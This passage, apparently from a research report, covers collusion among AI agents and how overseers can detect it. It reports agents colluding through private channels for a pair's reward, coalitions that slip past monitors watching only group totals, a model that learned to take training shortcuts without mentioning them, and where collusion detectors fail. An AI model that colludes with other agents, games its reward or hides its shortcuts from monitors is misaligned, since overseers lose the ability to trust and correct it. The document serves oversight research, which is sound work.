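| Private channel and instruction to maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count of 11 out of 19 is weak evidence by itself. If the channel made no difference and each model was equally likely to show an increase or a decrease, at least 11 would show an increase about a third of the time. The channel also gave each pair more chances to talk, so some may have gained through ordinary cooperation. In one private message, an agent suggested that the two avoid choosing the same job.

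The models whose messages looked most like collusion were not generally the ones that gained most from it. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". A monitor that reads only messages would falsely flag these agents and miss others that gained an advantage without discussing it.

An overseer who watches only the group's total results can also miss a coalition. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources usually gained an advantage over the other agents. Yet when these coalitions pursued their own reward, the overall result stayed close to that of an honest group. To detect them, an overseer would have had to check which agents benefited as well as how much the group achieved.

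### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack used this reasoning to find out why agents had joined it, but such reasoning is informative only if models keep writing down what affects their choices.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a training penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning, making it less informative. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

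Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During the run, signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about them in the first run.

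Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a sample of work at the start and 126 in a similar sample at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of the first set and 80 of the second, so the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted only mentioned shortcuts would have shown an improvement even though the problem had got worse. The model need not have intended to hide anything. Training had favoured reasoning that left shortcuts out, much as fear of punishment had led East Germans to keep their opinions to themselves.

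Watching more agents may not help much, because copies of one model have had the same training and may all leave out the same thing when they face the same task. If ten agents instead each had an independent 36.4% chance of leaving out a shortcut, all ten would do so only about four times in 100,000.

Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the relevant test did not exist yet. An overseer who relies on written reasoning should therefore test each new model for this ability.

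### Detectors that need to know who is colluding

Several of these methods are poorly suited to leaderless action because they need a designated set of colluders. Nakamura and colleagues' measure of advantage works only if someone has already decided whose results to compare with everyone else's. Deception Split does not require anyone to name the colluders, but it assumes that exactly two of the four agents are colluding.

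Mohsin and Rahman tested a more flexible method called a *scan statistic*. It searches every possible set of suspects for the one whose average score stands out most from the rest, adjusting for the size of the set. The table shows three methods applied to invented suspicion scores for a committee of four.

| Agents colluding | Suspicion scores | Deception Split | Scan statistic | Peak Suspicion |
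|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3.0, 2.9, 0.1, 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Three | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 0.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Four | 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The scan statistic works much better than Deception Split when three of the four agents collude. Both fail when all four collude, because the committee has no honest agent left to compare them with. Peak Suspicion still works in that case, because an overseer can compare the committee's highest score with the highest scores from honest committees.

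Leaderless action can easily produce such a group, as it did on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack. A list of suspects from the previous day would have missed most of the eventual participants, and soon the board had few other agents to compare them with.

Probes also depend on designated colluders for training data, which usually comes from agents that researchers have told to collude. Agents that drift into joint action never receive such an instruction.

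Similarity networks, price screens and Riedl's tests are a better match because they need no list of suspects. The overseer still has to decide which accounts, sellers or agents to analyse. That would have been difficult on the German wiki, where the edits did not show how many agents there were.
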